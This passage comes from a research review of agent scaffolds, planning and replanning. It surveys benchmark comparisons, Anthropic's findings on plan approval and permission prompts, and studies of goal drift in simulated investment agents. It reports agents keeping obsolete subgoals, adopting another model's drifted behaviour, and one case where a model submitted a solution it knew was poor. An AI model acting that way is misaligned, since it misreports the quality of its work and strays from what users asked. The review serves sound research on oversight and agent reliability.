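The idea that an agent needs very little software is older than most of these changes. In *How to Build an Agent*, Ball (2025) built a working code-editing agent in under 400 lines and described it as a language model, a loop and enough tokens. Mini-SWE-agent is smaller still, with a core of about 100 lines of Python, according to the *mini-swe-agent* project page. The team behind SWE-bench and SWE-agent wrote it to find out whether an agent a hundred times simpler could work nearly as well. It has no planner, to-do list or special tools, only a command line. The SWE-bench team calls it a simple ReAct loop and uses it to compare models on equal terms.

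Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports used in several of the studies above, have risen sharply in such scaffolds. Martin reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 49 percent in late 2024 with only a command line and a text editor. Lieret and Jimenez (2026), in *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, report 74 percent for Gemini 3 Pro in their scaffold. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first at 97.0 percent, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2, all run in mini-SWE-agent. Since the scaffolds stayed bare, the improvement must have come almost entirely from the models.

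These results show that a strong model doesn't need an imposed plan to fix this sort of bug. An added planning step could raise the best score by at most three percentage points. But Thangarajah and colleagues' much smaller model solved fewer bugs in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code.

A success rate of 97 percent is much weaker evidence about whether agents keep pursuing obsolete means. The hidden tests check the final code, so an agent can pass even if it spent half its time on useless work. The tasks are also short, averaging under ten minutes each for Opus 5, and their goals don't change, so a subgoal has little time to lose its purpose. The leaderboard also ranks three models in the same scaffold, which doesn't show how any of them would have done in another. According to a headline on the project page, mini-SWE-agent beats Claude Code and Codex on DeepSWE, another test. That would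 be a comparison of scaffolds, but the headline gives no scores.

### Removals that went wrong and structure that came back

Some removals have made agents worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traced a month of user complaints to three changes in its software. One changed the default amount of reasoning, another used the system prompt to shorten the model's answers, and the third changed how the software stored conversations, which dropped the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic had resolved all three by 20 April.

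When a model plans in its own reasoning, no separate file holds the plan, so deleting the reasoning deletes the plan too. If the scaffold removes the reasoning that explains why a cache was left half-written, even a model with good judgement might finish the cache because it no longer has that explanation. A minimal scaffold therefore still has to preserve the model's reasoning, even though it no longer organizes it.

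Newer models can also handle a given scaffold worse than older ones. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, found that Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields when calling the editing tool in Pi, a coding agent not made by Anthropic, while older Claude models didn't. The edits themselves were usually correct, but Pi rejected the calls and prompted the model to retry. One possible reason is that newer models have trained more heavily on their developer's own tools, which would fit the weak transfer between scaffolds that Qwen Team reported. Developers therefore can't assume that each new model will need less from a scaffold in every respect.

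On large jobs, some of the planning has moved into structures that the model creates. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic introduced "dynamic workflows", in which Claude writes a script for the task and the script runs many subagents in the background. This is a planner-worker system, because one model divides the work and others carry out the parts. The scaffold's developers no longer decide how to divide the work, but the script can be as rigid as the fixed plans of 2023. If it assigns the image cache to one subagent, that subagent may keep working on it after another has already made the page fast enough, unless Claude wrote a check for this into the script.

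Claude Code also has a command, `/goal`, that keeps a goal active over many turns. In a series of updates in August 2026, Anthropic made resumed sessions restore their goal, and made idle sessions check on long-running background work after 30 minutes, then after an hour, and then every two hours. The scaffold thus did more to preserve the goal in the same month that Anthropic removed the list of steps. This is a sensible exchange for avoiding steps that no longer serve the goal, because an agent has to compare its steps with the goal. However, the check-ins occur when an agent has been waiting for a long time, so they wouldn't interrupt one that is busy finishing an unnecessary cache.

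### Plan approval and other parts kept for people

Some parts of a scaffold exist for its users, and the argument about stale assumptions only partly applies to them. Martin recommends keeping separate tools for actions that developers want to secure, show to the user or record. For example, the model in Claude Code could edit files from the command line, but Wu told Willison that the team keeps a separate file editor so the software can recognize each change and ask the user to approve it.

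Of these parts, plan approval matters most to the question of replanning. In plan mode, Claude designs an approach before it writes any code, then calls a tool that "presents a plan for approval", according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. This tool needs the user's permission. Another tool asks the user multiple-choice questions and halts the agent until the user answers. Both tools were still in use in November 2026, after the to-do list was gone.

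Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans they see, compared with 3 percent of requests to run a single command. This suggests that users often want something different from what the model proposes, though the figure doesn't show how many of the rejected plans were bad or whether the revised ones were better. Better models may guess what users want more accurately, but there may be things only the user knows, such as whether a page has to stay fast next month.

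Asking people to approve single commands has worked less well. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, while an automated check stopped 89 percent. The testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Starting in August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers. Unlike most of the evidence for removing planning steps, this was a controlled comparison, but the testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose.

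The experiment also suggests a limit on explicit replanning by people. Users asked every five steps whether the plan was still right would probably soon give the same automatic yes. The automated check can't replace them in its current form, because it screens for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and would miss an unnecessary cache.

Pressure from users has removed some of the natural pauses in an agent's work. Wu says people dislike it when Claude finishes two of five parts and asks whether to continue, and her team is building tests to catch this behaviour. The question is usually a nuisance, but in the image cache example it might give the developer a chance to say that the page is already fast enough.

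Plan mode doesn't fill this gap by itself, because approval normally comes before the work starts. A developer may reasonably approve the image cache while the page is slow, but the approval step doesn't bring the plan back for review when the load time reaches 1.6 seconds. The current *Tools reference* does list a tool that lets Claude switch to plan mode on its own. Claude could use it to propose a revised plan partway through the work, but it would first have to notice that the old plan needed revising.

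## Measured effects of planning scaffolds on task success

Anthropic's engineers removed parts of their scaffolds because they expected newer models to manage without them. If stronger models also need less help with planning, a planning scaffold should help a weak model a lot and a strong model hardly at all. Several experiments in 2026 tested the same models on the same tasks in different scaffolds, and only some of the results fit this pattern.

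### Whether stronger models gain less

In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether the scaffolds that AI companies build for their own models outperform its simpler general-purpose ones. It compared them by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an agent completes about half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that adds deliberation before every action. An advisor suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, several more rate the proposals, and the software carries out only the highest-rated one.

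METR estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, an almost even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent, which favours Triframe but isn't statistically significant. A shortage of tokens doesn't seem to explain Claude Code's result, because raising its budget from 8 to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

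The company's scaffold included more planning in the Opus 4.5 comparison and less in the GPT-5 comparison. Claude Code prompts its model to keep a to-do list on long tasks and lets it start subagents to plan, and ReAct does neither. Codex suggests a to-do list but otherwise runs a simple loop, while Triframe reconsiders its strategy before each action. So the extra planning made no measurable difference to Opus 4.5 and may have helped GPT-5. METR's preliminary runs with its own two scaffolds suggest the same pattern, since Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Both were leading models of 2025, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain these results.

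In one of the Claude Code runs, a written plan seems to have hindered the agent. Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan for finding a solution and realized only at step four that its solution wasn't very good. It submitted the solution anyway instead of trying another approach. METR suggests that the model may have a strong drive to tick off items on a list and an aversion to unticking them, which would fit Shihipar's experience with the to-do list. METR doesn't report how often this happened or whether Opus 4.5 was more willing to start over in ReAct. Prompting the agent to review the plan again might not have helped, since it had already recognized the problem without acting on it. A replanner that controlled the next step could have scheduled a new attempt.

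Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the premise directly. Before collecting any data, Starace registered the prediction that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to their scaffold. GAIA is a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that call for web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, allowed three attempts at each, and ran five models in three scaffolds:

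- ReAct, with no separate planning.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which a planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out, and a rater checks the answer. If the rater rejects it, the planner revises the plan.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes one plan without using tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the harder questions and, for both levels, the gap in points between each model's best and worst scaffold. It leaves out attempts that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models.

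| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap, harder questions | Gap, easier questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 4 |

On the easier questions, the gap shrank across the three Claude models from Haiku to Opus, as predicted, but Opus had the largest gap on the harder questions. Starace concludes that the effect of scaffolds will not necessarily shrink as models improve.

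Much of Opus's 28-point gap may have nothing to do with planning. Starace used an existing ReAct agent without changing its tools, so it had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool, and it had no text editor. Opus did about equally well in the two planning scaffolds, which shared the same tools, so nearly all of its gap is between those scaffolds and ReAct, which differed from them in both tools and planning. The 28-point figure also excludes attempts affected by the software fault, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The fault arose when a model tried to fetch a web page, so the excluded attempts may have involved harder questions, and the true gap is probably between the two figures.

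Starace also turned reasoning mode off for every model, departing from the registered plan because the cost of reasoning was unpredictable. With reasoning off, Opus 4.7 gets little chance to deliberate before acting unless the scaffold makes it write a plan. Thangarajah and colleagues' 15-point gain from supplied plans also came from a model with reasoning disabled. Both results suggest that planning helps, but not that the scaffold must trigger it. Disabling reasoning may also help explain why Opus 4.7 did much better with a planner while METR's Opus 4.5 did not, although the tasks and tools also differed.

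Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, tested the related assumption that stronger models work best with simpler scaffolds. Six models each attempted 24 small file-editing and data tasks under three prompts. The light prompt had two lines. The balanced prompt added four steps (plan, execute, check and respond) and a list of permitted files. The strict prompt had six stages, including verification and recovery, and explicit success criteria.

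The best prompt did not get steadily simpler as models got stronger. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast commercial model, completed 95.8 percent of the tasks with the light prompt, 58.3 percent with the balanced one and 66.7 percent with the strict one. Qwen3.5-122B, which ran with reasoning on, completed 87.5, 75.0 and 91.7 percent, in the same order. Among the small models, Qwen3.5-2B completed 0, 58.3 and 4.2 percent, while Gemma4-e2B completed 91.7 percent with all three prompts.

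These results are weak evidence about planning and even weaker evidence about replanning. Cho ran each combination only once, and the reasoning model completed just one more task with the strict prompt than with the light one. With the two longer prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-122B failed 26 times in total. In 25 of those failures, the answer was in the wrong format, often because the model wrote an explanation where the task called for structured data. All three prompts also included the full contents of every file, so an agent had little to discover midway that could make its plan out of date. Cho does show that instructions to plan can lower a capable model's score for reasons unrelated to the quality of its plans.

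### Plans that agents read and plans that software enforces

A plan can only help if it affects what the agent does. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) compared plans that are only in an agent's context with plans that the software enforces. They tested three open models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (the text game of household chores that Yao and colleagues used for ReAct), SWE-bench Verified, and the web tasks Mind2Web and WebArena.

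Each model worked in a plain ReAct loop, in the same loop with a plan it had written beforehand, and in four executors that each enforce a different kind of plan:

- The predefined executor works through a complete plan and never replans.
- The sequential executor is a planner-executor-replanner loop.
- The hierarchical executor splits the task into subgoals, splits those further, and hands the pieces to workers.
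- The search executor writes up to four competing plans, carries out each one in a freshly reset environment, and has a judge choose the best run.

Putting a plan in the context did little by itself, raising the success rate in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark and lowering it in the other six. Agents often didn't follow the plan as written. Oota and colleagues used a program to check whether a run included every step of the plan in the right order, with other actions allowed in between. They report that only 22 to 45 percent of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench passed, though their detailed results show 12 percent for Gemma on SWE-bench. On WebArena, 42 to 68 percent passed. Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, depending on the model, but only 5 to 21 percent of those with six or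 seven.

Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake, but a run fails this check if the agent skips a single step for any reason. An agent that dropped the image cache after measuring 1.6 seconds would count as not preserving its plan. The check is also imprecise. Two people who independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71, and the program agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other.

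Enforcing the plan had a much larger effect. With DeepSeek, the success rate on ALFWorld rose from 0.48 with a plan in the context to 0.92 with the search executor, the best executor there. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 0.36 to 0.44 with the hierarchical executor, the best on that benchmark. The executor that replans achieved neither of these results.

The search executor gets several attempts from a clean start, which an agent doing real work often can't have. To see how much this mattered, the researchers ran the plain ReAct agent three times per task and had the same judge pick a run. Its success on ALFWorld rose from 0.44 to 0.53, so extra attempts explain only a small part of the difference. On SWE-bench, three ReAct attempts reached 0.41, about 3 points below the hierarchical executor.

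Unlike Starace, Oota and colleagues left reasoning on while the agents worked, but by default they did not pass a model's earlier reasoning back to it on later turns. After each action, a ReAct agent would therefore lose any plan it had not written in its visible output. The enforced executors kept their plans in the software. Some of their advantage may come from simply keeping a plan between turns, which a minimal scaffold could also do by preserving the model's reasoning.

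The researchers also asked each model to choose an executor after reading the task, but the choices did no better than assigning the same mix of executors to tasks at random. Letting the model reason before choosing didn't reliably help, and for DeepSeek on ALFWorld it lowered success from 0.72 to 0.66. This is some evidence against the idea that a reasoning model can tell how much planning a task needs. But the models may have had little to gain by choosing well, because on most benchmarks three attempts with the best single executor succeeded about as often as a perfect choice among all four.

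### Replanning compared with a fixed plan

Of these results, the comparison between the sequential and predefined executors comes closest to isolating the effect of replanning. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with a fixed plan, then with replanning, and the difference in percentage points.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 55.6 → 63.3 (+7.7) | 55.0 → 66.2 (+11.2) | 51.5 → 55.0 (+3.5) |
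| Mind2Web | 4.8 → 5.3 (+0.5) | 3.6 → 3.2 (−0.4) | 14.7 → 11.4 (−3.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.2 → 39.5 (+2.3) | 30.3 → 23.9 (−6.4) | 24.7 → 17.0 (−7.7) |
| WebArena | 37.2 → 38.9 (+1.7) | 36.4 → 31.5 (−4.9) | 29.0 → 36.4 (+7.4) |

Replanning did better in seven of the twelve cases, and the average difference was only about one point. It helped all three models on ALFWorld, where the agent starts without knowing where anything is and each cupboard it opens can change the plan. It made Qwen and Gemma worse on SWE-bench, where the researchers had blocked the agents from running tests. Without tests, a replanner has little new evidence about whether a fix works, so it may revise a sound plan without good reason. DeepSeek gained on every benchmark, but outside ALFWorld its gains were no larger than the usual variation between repeated runs.

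The agents with and without a replanner also differed in their executor prompts and plan lengths. The predefined executor's prompt describes each step as a hint to ignore if the task needs something else. On ALFWorld, it also includes an instruction to stop if the task is already complete. The sequential executor's prompt contains neither instruction. The agents without a replanner were therefore explicitly allowed to skip steps that no longer served the goal, which would tend to reduce any advantage from replanning. The predefined planner could write up to eight steps, while the sequential planner was told to aim for two to five. On ALFWorld, their plans averaged about six and four steps, respectively.

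The agents also did not follow the fixed plans closely. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek completed an average of 1.4 of the 4.8 steps in its predefined plans. So the experiment comes closer to comparing a separate replanner with an executor that has a rough plan and may use its own judgement. That is arguably a more useful comparison for a developer deciding whether a reasoning model still needs a replanner. On these benchmarks, the replanner was clearly better only in the household game.

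Starace's two planning scaffolds allow a similar comparison because they had the same tools, but only one could revise its plan. On the harder questions, that scaffold scored 26 points higher with Haiku, 3.5 with Sonnet and 1.3 with Opus. It scored 4 points lower with GPT-5.5 and 11 points lower with Gemini. Only the differences for Haiku and Gemini are statistically distinguishable from zero. This pattern, a large benefit for the weakest model and little or none for the others, is closer to what the premise predicts, although Starace's overall test went against the premise.

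But Haiku's 26 points can't all be credited to replanning. With a single fixed plan, Haiku did worse than in ReAct at both levels, so committing to a plan may have harmed it more than revising one helped. Planner-actor-rater also includes a rater that checks whether the answer is correct and properly formatted. If the rater rejects the answer, the agent gets another chance, which could help even with an unchanged plan. Because the planner revises only after a rejection, replanning can't prevent unnecessary work on the way to that answer.

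Starace also measured how often an attempt that ran into a tool error still ended in a correct answer. On the harder questions, 38 percent of such attempts did so with ReAct, 57 percent with planner-actor-rater and 51 percent with planner-then-executor. Planner-then-executor, which never formally revised its plan, thus recovered nearly as often as planner-actor-rater, which could. Differences in tools may explain part of ReAct's lower figure.

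Removing only the replanner from a working system is a cleaner way to measure what replanning adds. *GraphThink* (2026) does this for an agent that plans household tasks in ALFRED, a simulated home. Success fell by 8.2 and 8.9 percent in the two settings tested. The replanner runs after errors and after each completed subtask. Disabling only replanning after errors lowered success by 4.1 and 4.6 percent, and disabling only replanning after subtasks lowered it by 4.8 and 4.5 percent.

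The second trigger matters here because it prompts a review when nothing has failed. In this system, checking the plan after a success helped about as much as repairing it after an error. The reviews compare the plan with what the agent has found in its surroundings, so they could in principle catch an obsolete step, but the success rate doesn't show whether they caught unnecessary steps or missing ones. The system also depends on replanning to deal with surprises, whereas a reasoning model in a minimal scaffold can change its next action without a replanner, so removing the replanner should lower its success rate less.

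Replanning can also be worthwhile when it is infrequent. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compares agents that reason before every tool call with agents that write a full plan and revise it only on demand. On questions that require looking up and combining facts, both were about equally accurate, but those that replanned on demand used a third to half as many tokens. The study limits its conclusion to well-defined tasks with external data. Replanning on demand works well if the important surprises are visible, such as a failed search, but the 1.6-second load time in the image-cache example would produce no error to prompt a review.

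*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) examines how replanning changes the plan itself. After exploring a website, the agents replanned once, and both their success rate and the share of subgoals they completed rose substantially. Their plans also became less similar to human-written plans. For plans in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, the share of steps missing compared with the human plans rose from 2.2 to 14.5 percent. Since success also rose, some of the missing steps may have been unnecessary. But the agents replanned with knowledge from their first attempt, so the improvement reflects both the revised plan and their knowledge of the website.

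### Why comparisons of whole scaffolds can't isolate replanning

Scaffolds differ in many ways at once, and the combined effect can be large. In August 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs the same models in more than one scaffold. In the most extreme cases, switching from a general scaffold to one designed for the benchmark cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. After accounting for cost and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in performance than the choice of model. On GAIA, the same switch helped some models and harmed others.

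Gundlach and colleagues list what a scaffold may control, including tools, memory, prompts, calls to other models and self-criticism, and say their data can't separate the effects of these parts. An agent might be cheaper to run because it replans well, or because its search tool returns shorter pages. We therefore can't infer the size of the replanning effect from the size of the scaffold effect.

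Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the choice of scaffold had a large effect on token use but not on success. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source coding scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. The tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, while each model's success rate varied by no more than 8 points between scaffolds. All but the largest of those differences in success could easily be due to chance. Each scaffold also had its own typical failures with both models, such as running out of turns or sitting idle until time ran out.

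To isolate the effect of replanning, an experimenter would have to keep the model, tools, prompts and step limit the same, preserve the model's reasoning between steps, and switch only the replanning call on and off. Even then, the call would also give the model another chance to think and would repeat the goal near the end of the context, which may help a model that has lost track of its task. A third group of agents could get an equally long call that restates the goal without asking for a revised plan. If they did as well as the agents that replanned, the benefit would come from the reminder or the extra thinking rather than the revised plan. None of the studies above includes such a group.

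### What task success leaves out

Even a perfectly controlled experiment could miss the effect if it measured only task success, because an agent that finishes an unneeded image cache usually passes the same tests as one that stops. For a replanning module to raise the success rate by catching obsolete steps, several things have to happen in the same task:

change in success = P(a step becomes obsolete) × P(only the module catches it) × P(finishing the step would have made the task fail)

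Suppose that a step becomes obsolete in 10 percent of tasks, that in 20 percent of these cases the replanning module catches an obsolete step the model's own reasoning would have missed, and that finishing the step would have ruined the result in 10 percent of those. These numbers are invented but not especially pessimistic. The module would then prevent unnecessary work in one task out of 50, but it would add only one expected success in the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. At a success rate near 50 percent, an experimenter would need about 500,000 independent tasks with the module and as many without it for the expected difference in success rate to reach twice its standard error.

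A tight step limit makes the success rate more informative, because an agent that wastes steps may not finish. Oota and colleagues allowed 24 environment steps, so obsolete work could have caused some of the agents' failures. But an agent can also run out of steps by exploring too much or repeatedly repairing a bad solution, and the success rate doesn't show which of these happened.

The two mistakes a replanner can make when reviewing a plan also affect task success unequally. If it drops a step the task needs, the agent is likely to fail and the score falls. If it keeps an obsolete step, the agent does unnecessary work but the score usually stays the same. A developer who tunes a scaffold for success alone will therefore tend to favour replanners that leave plans intact, and may conclude that replanning is useless or harmful when it is saving work.

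Cost is more sensitive than success rate to obsolete work, as Vats and Golev's results suggest, with similar success rates but 40-fold differences in cost. But cost alone is hard to interpret, because an agent can use few tokens either by dropping unnecessary steps or by never checking whether they are necessary. Replanning also uses tokens, so a module that prevented a small amount of unnecessary work could still raise the total. To measure directly how well replanning prevents obsolete work, an experimenter has to know when a step stopped serving the goal and count how much work the agent put into it afterwards.

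## Whether agents notice that a subgoal no longer serves the goal

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a subgoal that stopped serving the main goal at a known point. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund, and its main goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The researchers told it to maximize profit and ignore emissions until the fund held $5 billion, because a fund of that size could make larger environmental investments.

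Profit was therefore a subgoal with a stated purpose and end. Nobody told the agent when the fund reached $5 billion, so it had to look up the figure with a tool and recognize that the profit phase was over. It then had to buy low-emission stocks and sell the others. The researchers set the length of the profit phase in advance, at up to 64 steps, and tracked the agent's trades for ten steps afterwards.

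They compared each run with a baseline in which an agent had pursued low emissions from the start, and calculated two scores, setting any negative result to zero:

drift through action = baseline share of money put into low-emission stocks − the tested agent's share

drift through inaction = tested agent's share of portfolio still in the old stocks − the baseline share

If the baseline agent put 80 percent of its available money into low-emission stocks and the tested agent put in 60 percent, the first score is 0.2. Buying more of the old stocks is like writing more of an unneeded image cache, while failing to sell them is like leaving the half-built cache connected to the page.

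All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs and barely drifted through inaction, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell in between. Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. Haiku, for example, often stopped buying the old stocks but kept the ones it had.

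A long context alone doesn't seem to explain the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift grew with the number of random replies. They take this as suggestive evidence that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind that conclusion were not statistically significant. If they are right, that is a reason to use a replanner with a fresh prompt.

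The experiment had no replanning condition to test this, and none of the four models was a reasoning model. The instructions also made the switch easier than in the image-cache example, because they stated when the subgoal would end and what to do next.

### Newer models and inherited histories

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without reasoning. They ran most conditions ten times and scored each portfolio from 0 (fully fitted the current goal) to 1 (fully opposed it). In the simplest condition, the goal stayed the same for 30 steps while the agent received emails and news articles pressing it to abandon that goal. All the newer models stayed at or near zero, while GPT-4o mini drifted.

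The models did less well when they had to give up a subgoal. In this version, the agent reduced emissions until the fund met a target and then had to maximize profit. After 32 steps of reducing emissions, the newer models consistently recognized that the goal had changed, and most drifted little, though Qwen3-235B and both versions of Sonnet 4.5 drifted more. In one run, Qwen3-235B correctly reasoned that only profit now mattered and named two poor stocks as prime candidates to sell, but kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. This resembles METR's run in which Opus 4.5 submitted a solution it knew was poor.

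In another test, new models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. With the goal unchanged and the pressure continuing, Qwen3-235B and Gemini without reasoning adopted the older model's behaviour. The reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. When the inherited history included 32 steps on a subgoal and ten more steps after the subgoal should have ended, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

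An agent that resumes its own work also reads a history, and one condition tested this case. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched, writing in one run, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably.

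These results give some support to internalized planning, since reasoning helped Sonnet question its own past actions and several models changed course without outside review. But reasoning didn't prevent Sonnet from drifting after a completed subgoal, so the benefit wasn't general. The kind of task also mattered, as most of the models recovered fully from GPT-4o mini's history in a simulated emergency room, where agents ordered a queue of patients.

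An old plan to build a cache, and the record of work on it, can make further work look normal to an agent that reads them. A replanner that reads the same history could be misled in the same way. Menon and colleagues didn't include a replanner, so their results can't show whether a separate review would have helped the models that failed.

### New information in the middle of reasoning

Information can also arrive while a model is still reasoning, before it acts. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) stopped open-weight reasoning models partway through mathematics and programming problems, inserted a correction to the problem, and let them continue. The correction changed the right answer, so previously sound reasoning could now lead to a wrong one. Their main results cover Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2.

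Corrections reduced accuracy by up to 60 percent, and late corrections reduced it most. When a correction was inserted 30 percent of the way through, about 80 percent of the errors that followed involved what the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model questioned whether the correction was genuine and often went back to the original problem, even though it had been told to expect updates.

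Two other types of failure occurred when the researchers hurried the model without changing the problem. When they cut off its reasoning, it sometimes continued reasoning inside its answer (which they call leakage), and the answer could become ten times longer than usual. When they only asked it to go faster, it sometimes abandoned its reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer (panic). Self-doubt is the failure relevant to obsolete subgoals, because the model has the new information but still works from the old.

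Wu and colleagues then added a short passage after the correction, written as if by the model, stating that the update was genuine and that the reasoning needed updating. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems but only reduced it on harder mathematics and programming. The passage works somewhat like a forced replanning step, but it also affirms that the correction is genuine, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

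With the added passage, the models usually needed less total reasoning than a restart would have required. On programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B never needed more than 110 percent of its original reasoning. Revising partway through can therefore save work, at least when the model accepts the new information.

### When the user changes the request

In most tests from 2026, a user announces that the goal has changed. This removes much of the difficulty of the image-cache example, since the agent doesn't have to discover the change. It still has to work out which parts of its earlier work the change affects.

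In *When Users Change Their Mind*, the new message arrived 60 percent of the way through a web task. When it corrected a mistake in the request, agents that never received it almost always failed, while Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in more than half of the tasks within about 15 actions of receiving it. When the message withdrew a requirement, agents that never received it succeeded much more often than they did with corrections, and the main benefit of receiving it was finishing sooner. Withdrawn requirements are the closer match to an unneeded cache, and here too the success rate leaves out much of the unnecessary work.

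*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested nine models with their default reasoning settings. Each conversation ended with a known problem but began with missing details, details the user later changed, or a different task. Six such changes lowered GPT-5.5's score on school mathematics from 99.0 to 80.5 percent. Changing two details lowered it only to 97.0 percent, but switching tasks twice lowered it to 87.5 percent.

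The strongest models lost less on software bugs. With all six changes, GPT-5.5 fell from 86 to 80 percent (three bugs out of 50) and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 86 to 84 percent (one bug). Some other models scored zero, including GPT-5.1, which often ran out of tool calls before finishing. Running out is weak evidence that a model was still following the old request.

One comparison comes fairly close to testing explicit replanning. On database questions, the researchers either reminded GPT-5.5 at every turn to reread the conversation or restated the whole current request for it. Both helped. After task switches, the full restatement raised its score from 65 to 75 percent, still below the 80 percent it scored when it received the final request in a single message. So a reasoning model could benefit from outside help in keeping track of the goal even with the whole conversation in its context. The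 remaining gap suggests that knowing the current goal isn't always enough to act on it.

In the conversation study by Zhang and colleagues, where listing the current requirements raised the average score, the user mentioned constraints and later withdrew them. The study kept only constraints that would make the answer wrong if the model still obeyed them. In the hardest condition, which also included changed requirements, Claude Opus 4.7 completely solved 18.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 59.2 percent when it received only the final request. Length alone doesn't explain the loss, because conversations of the same length with no changes lowered another model's score only slightly.

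The added step listed requirements and deleted conclusions that depended on a withdrawn one. For instance, if the developer stopped caring about page speed, the step would remove both the two-second target and the plan to build a cache to meet it. Khan and Lespérance built the same link between parent goal and subgoal into their logical agents.

However, the gain may come simply from reviewing the conversation. In a rerun, the full system scored 0.428, while two simpler recaps with the same number of model calls and the same token budget scored 0.403 and 0.441, differences within the margin of error. In a separate experiment, training a smaller model to do this tracking in its own reasoning raised its score from 0.296 to 0.461 with no added step. Models can evidently learn to do the tracking internally, though the training slightly lowered the model's score on requests that never changed.

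### Rewriting the goal or starting again

A test with more recent models shows which part of a review may help. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) revised the request during 181 web tasks, always after the agent had completed a particular stage, such as its first search. Some revisions added a requirement, some replaced one, and others replaced one only if the agent found that a certain condition held on the website, such as daytime flights costing over $150 more than overnight ones.

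Claude Opus 5.5 fully completed 36.5 percent of the tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol 28.2 percent and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 43.1 percent. These figures don't show that revisions caused the failures. In 30 tasks that only added requirements, the researchers compared giving the request gradually with giving it all at the start. Across five models, giving it gradually improved 32 percent of the results, worsened 28 percent and left the rest unchanged.

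The conditional revisions are the most relevant, because the agent has to compare something it observes with what the user wants. They weren't consistently harder than the others, and on the simpler tasks four of the five models scored lowest on another kind of revision. Models can therefore often act on a condition a user has stated, although in one failed run an agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable and then chose the more expensive one. In the image-cache example, though, nobody tells the agent that a load time under two seconds is a reason to stop building.

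Zhang and colleagues also tested six ways of handling a revision with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The table gives the average share of requirements satisfied and the number of steps taken.

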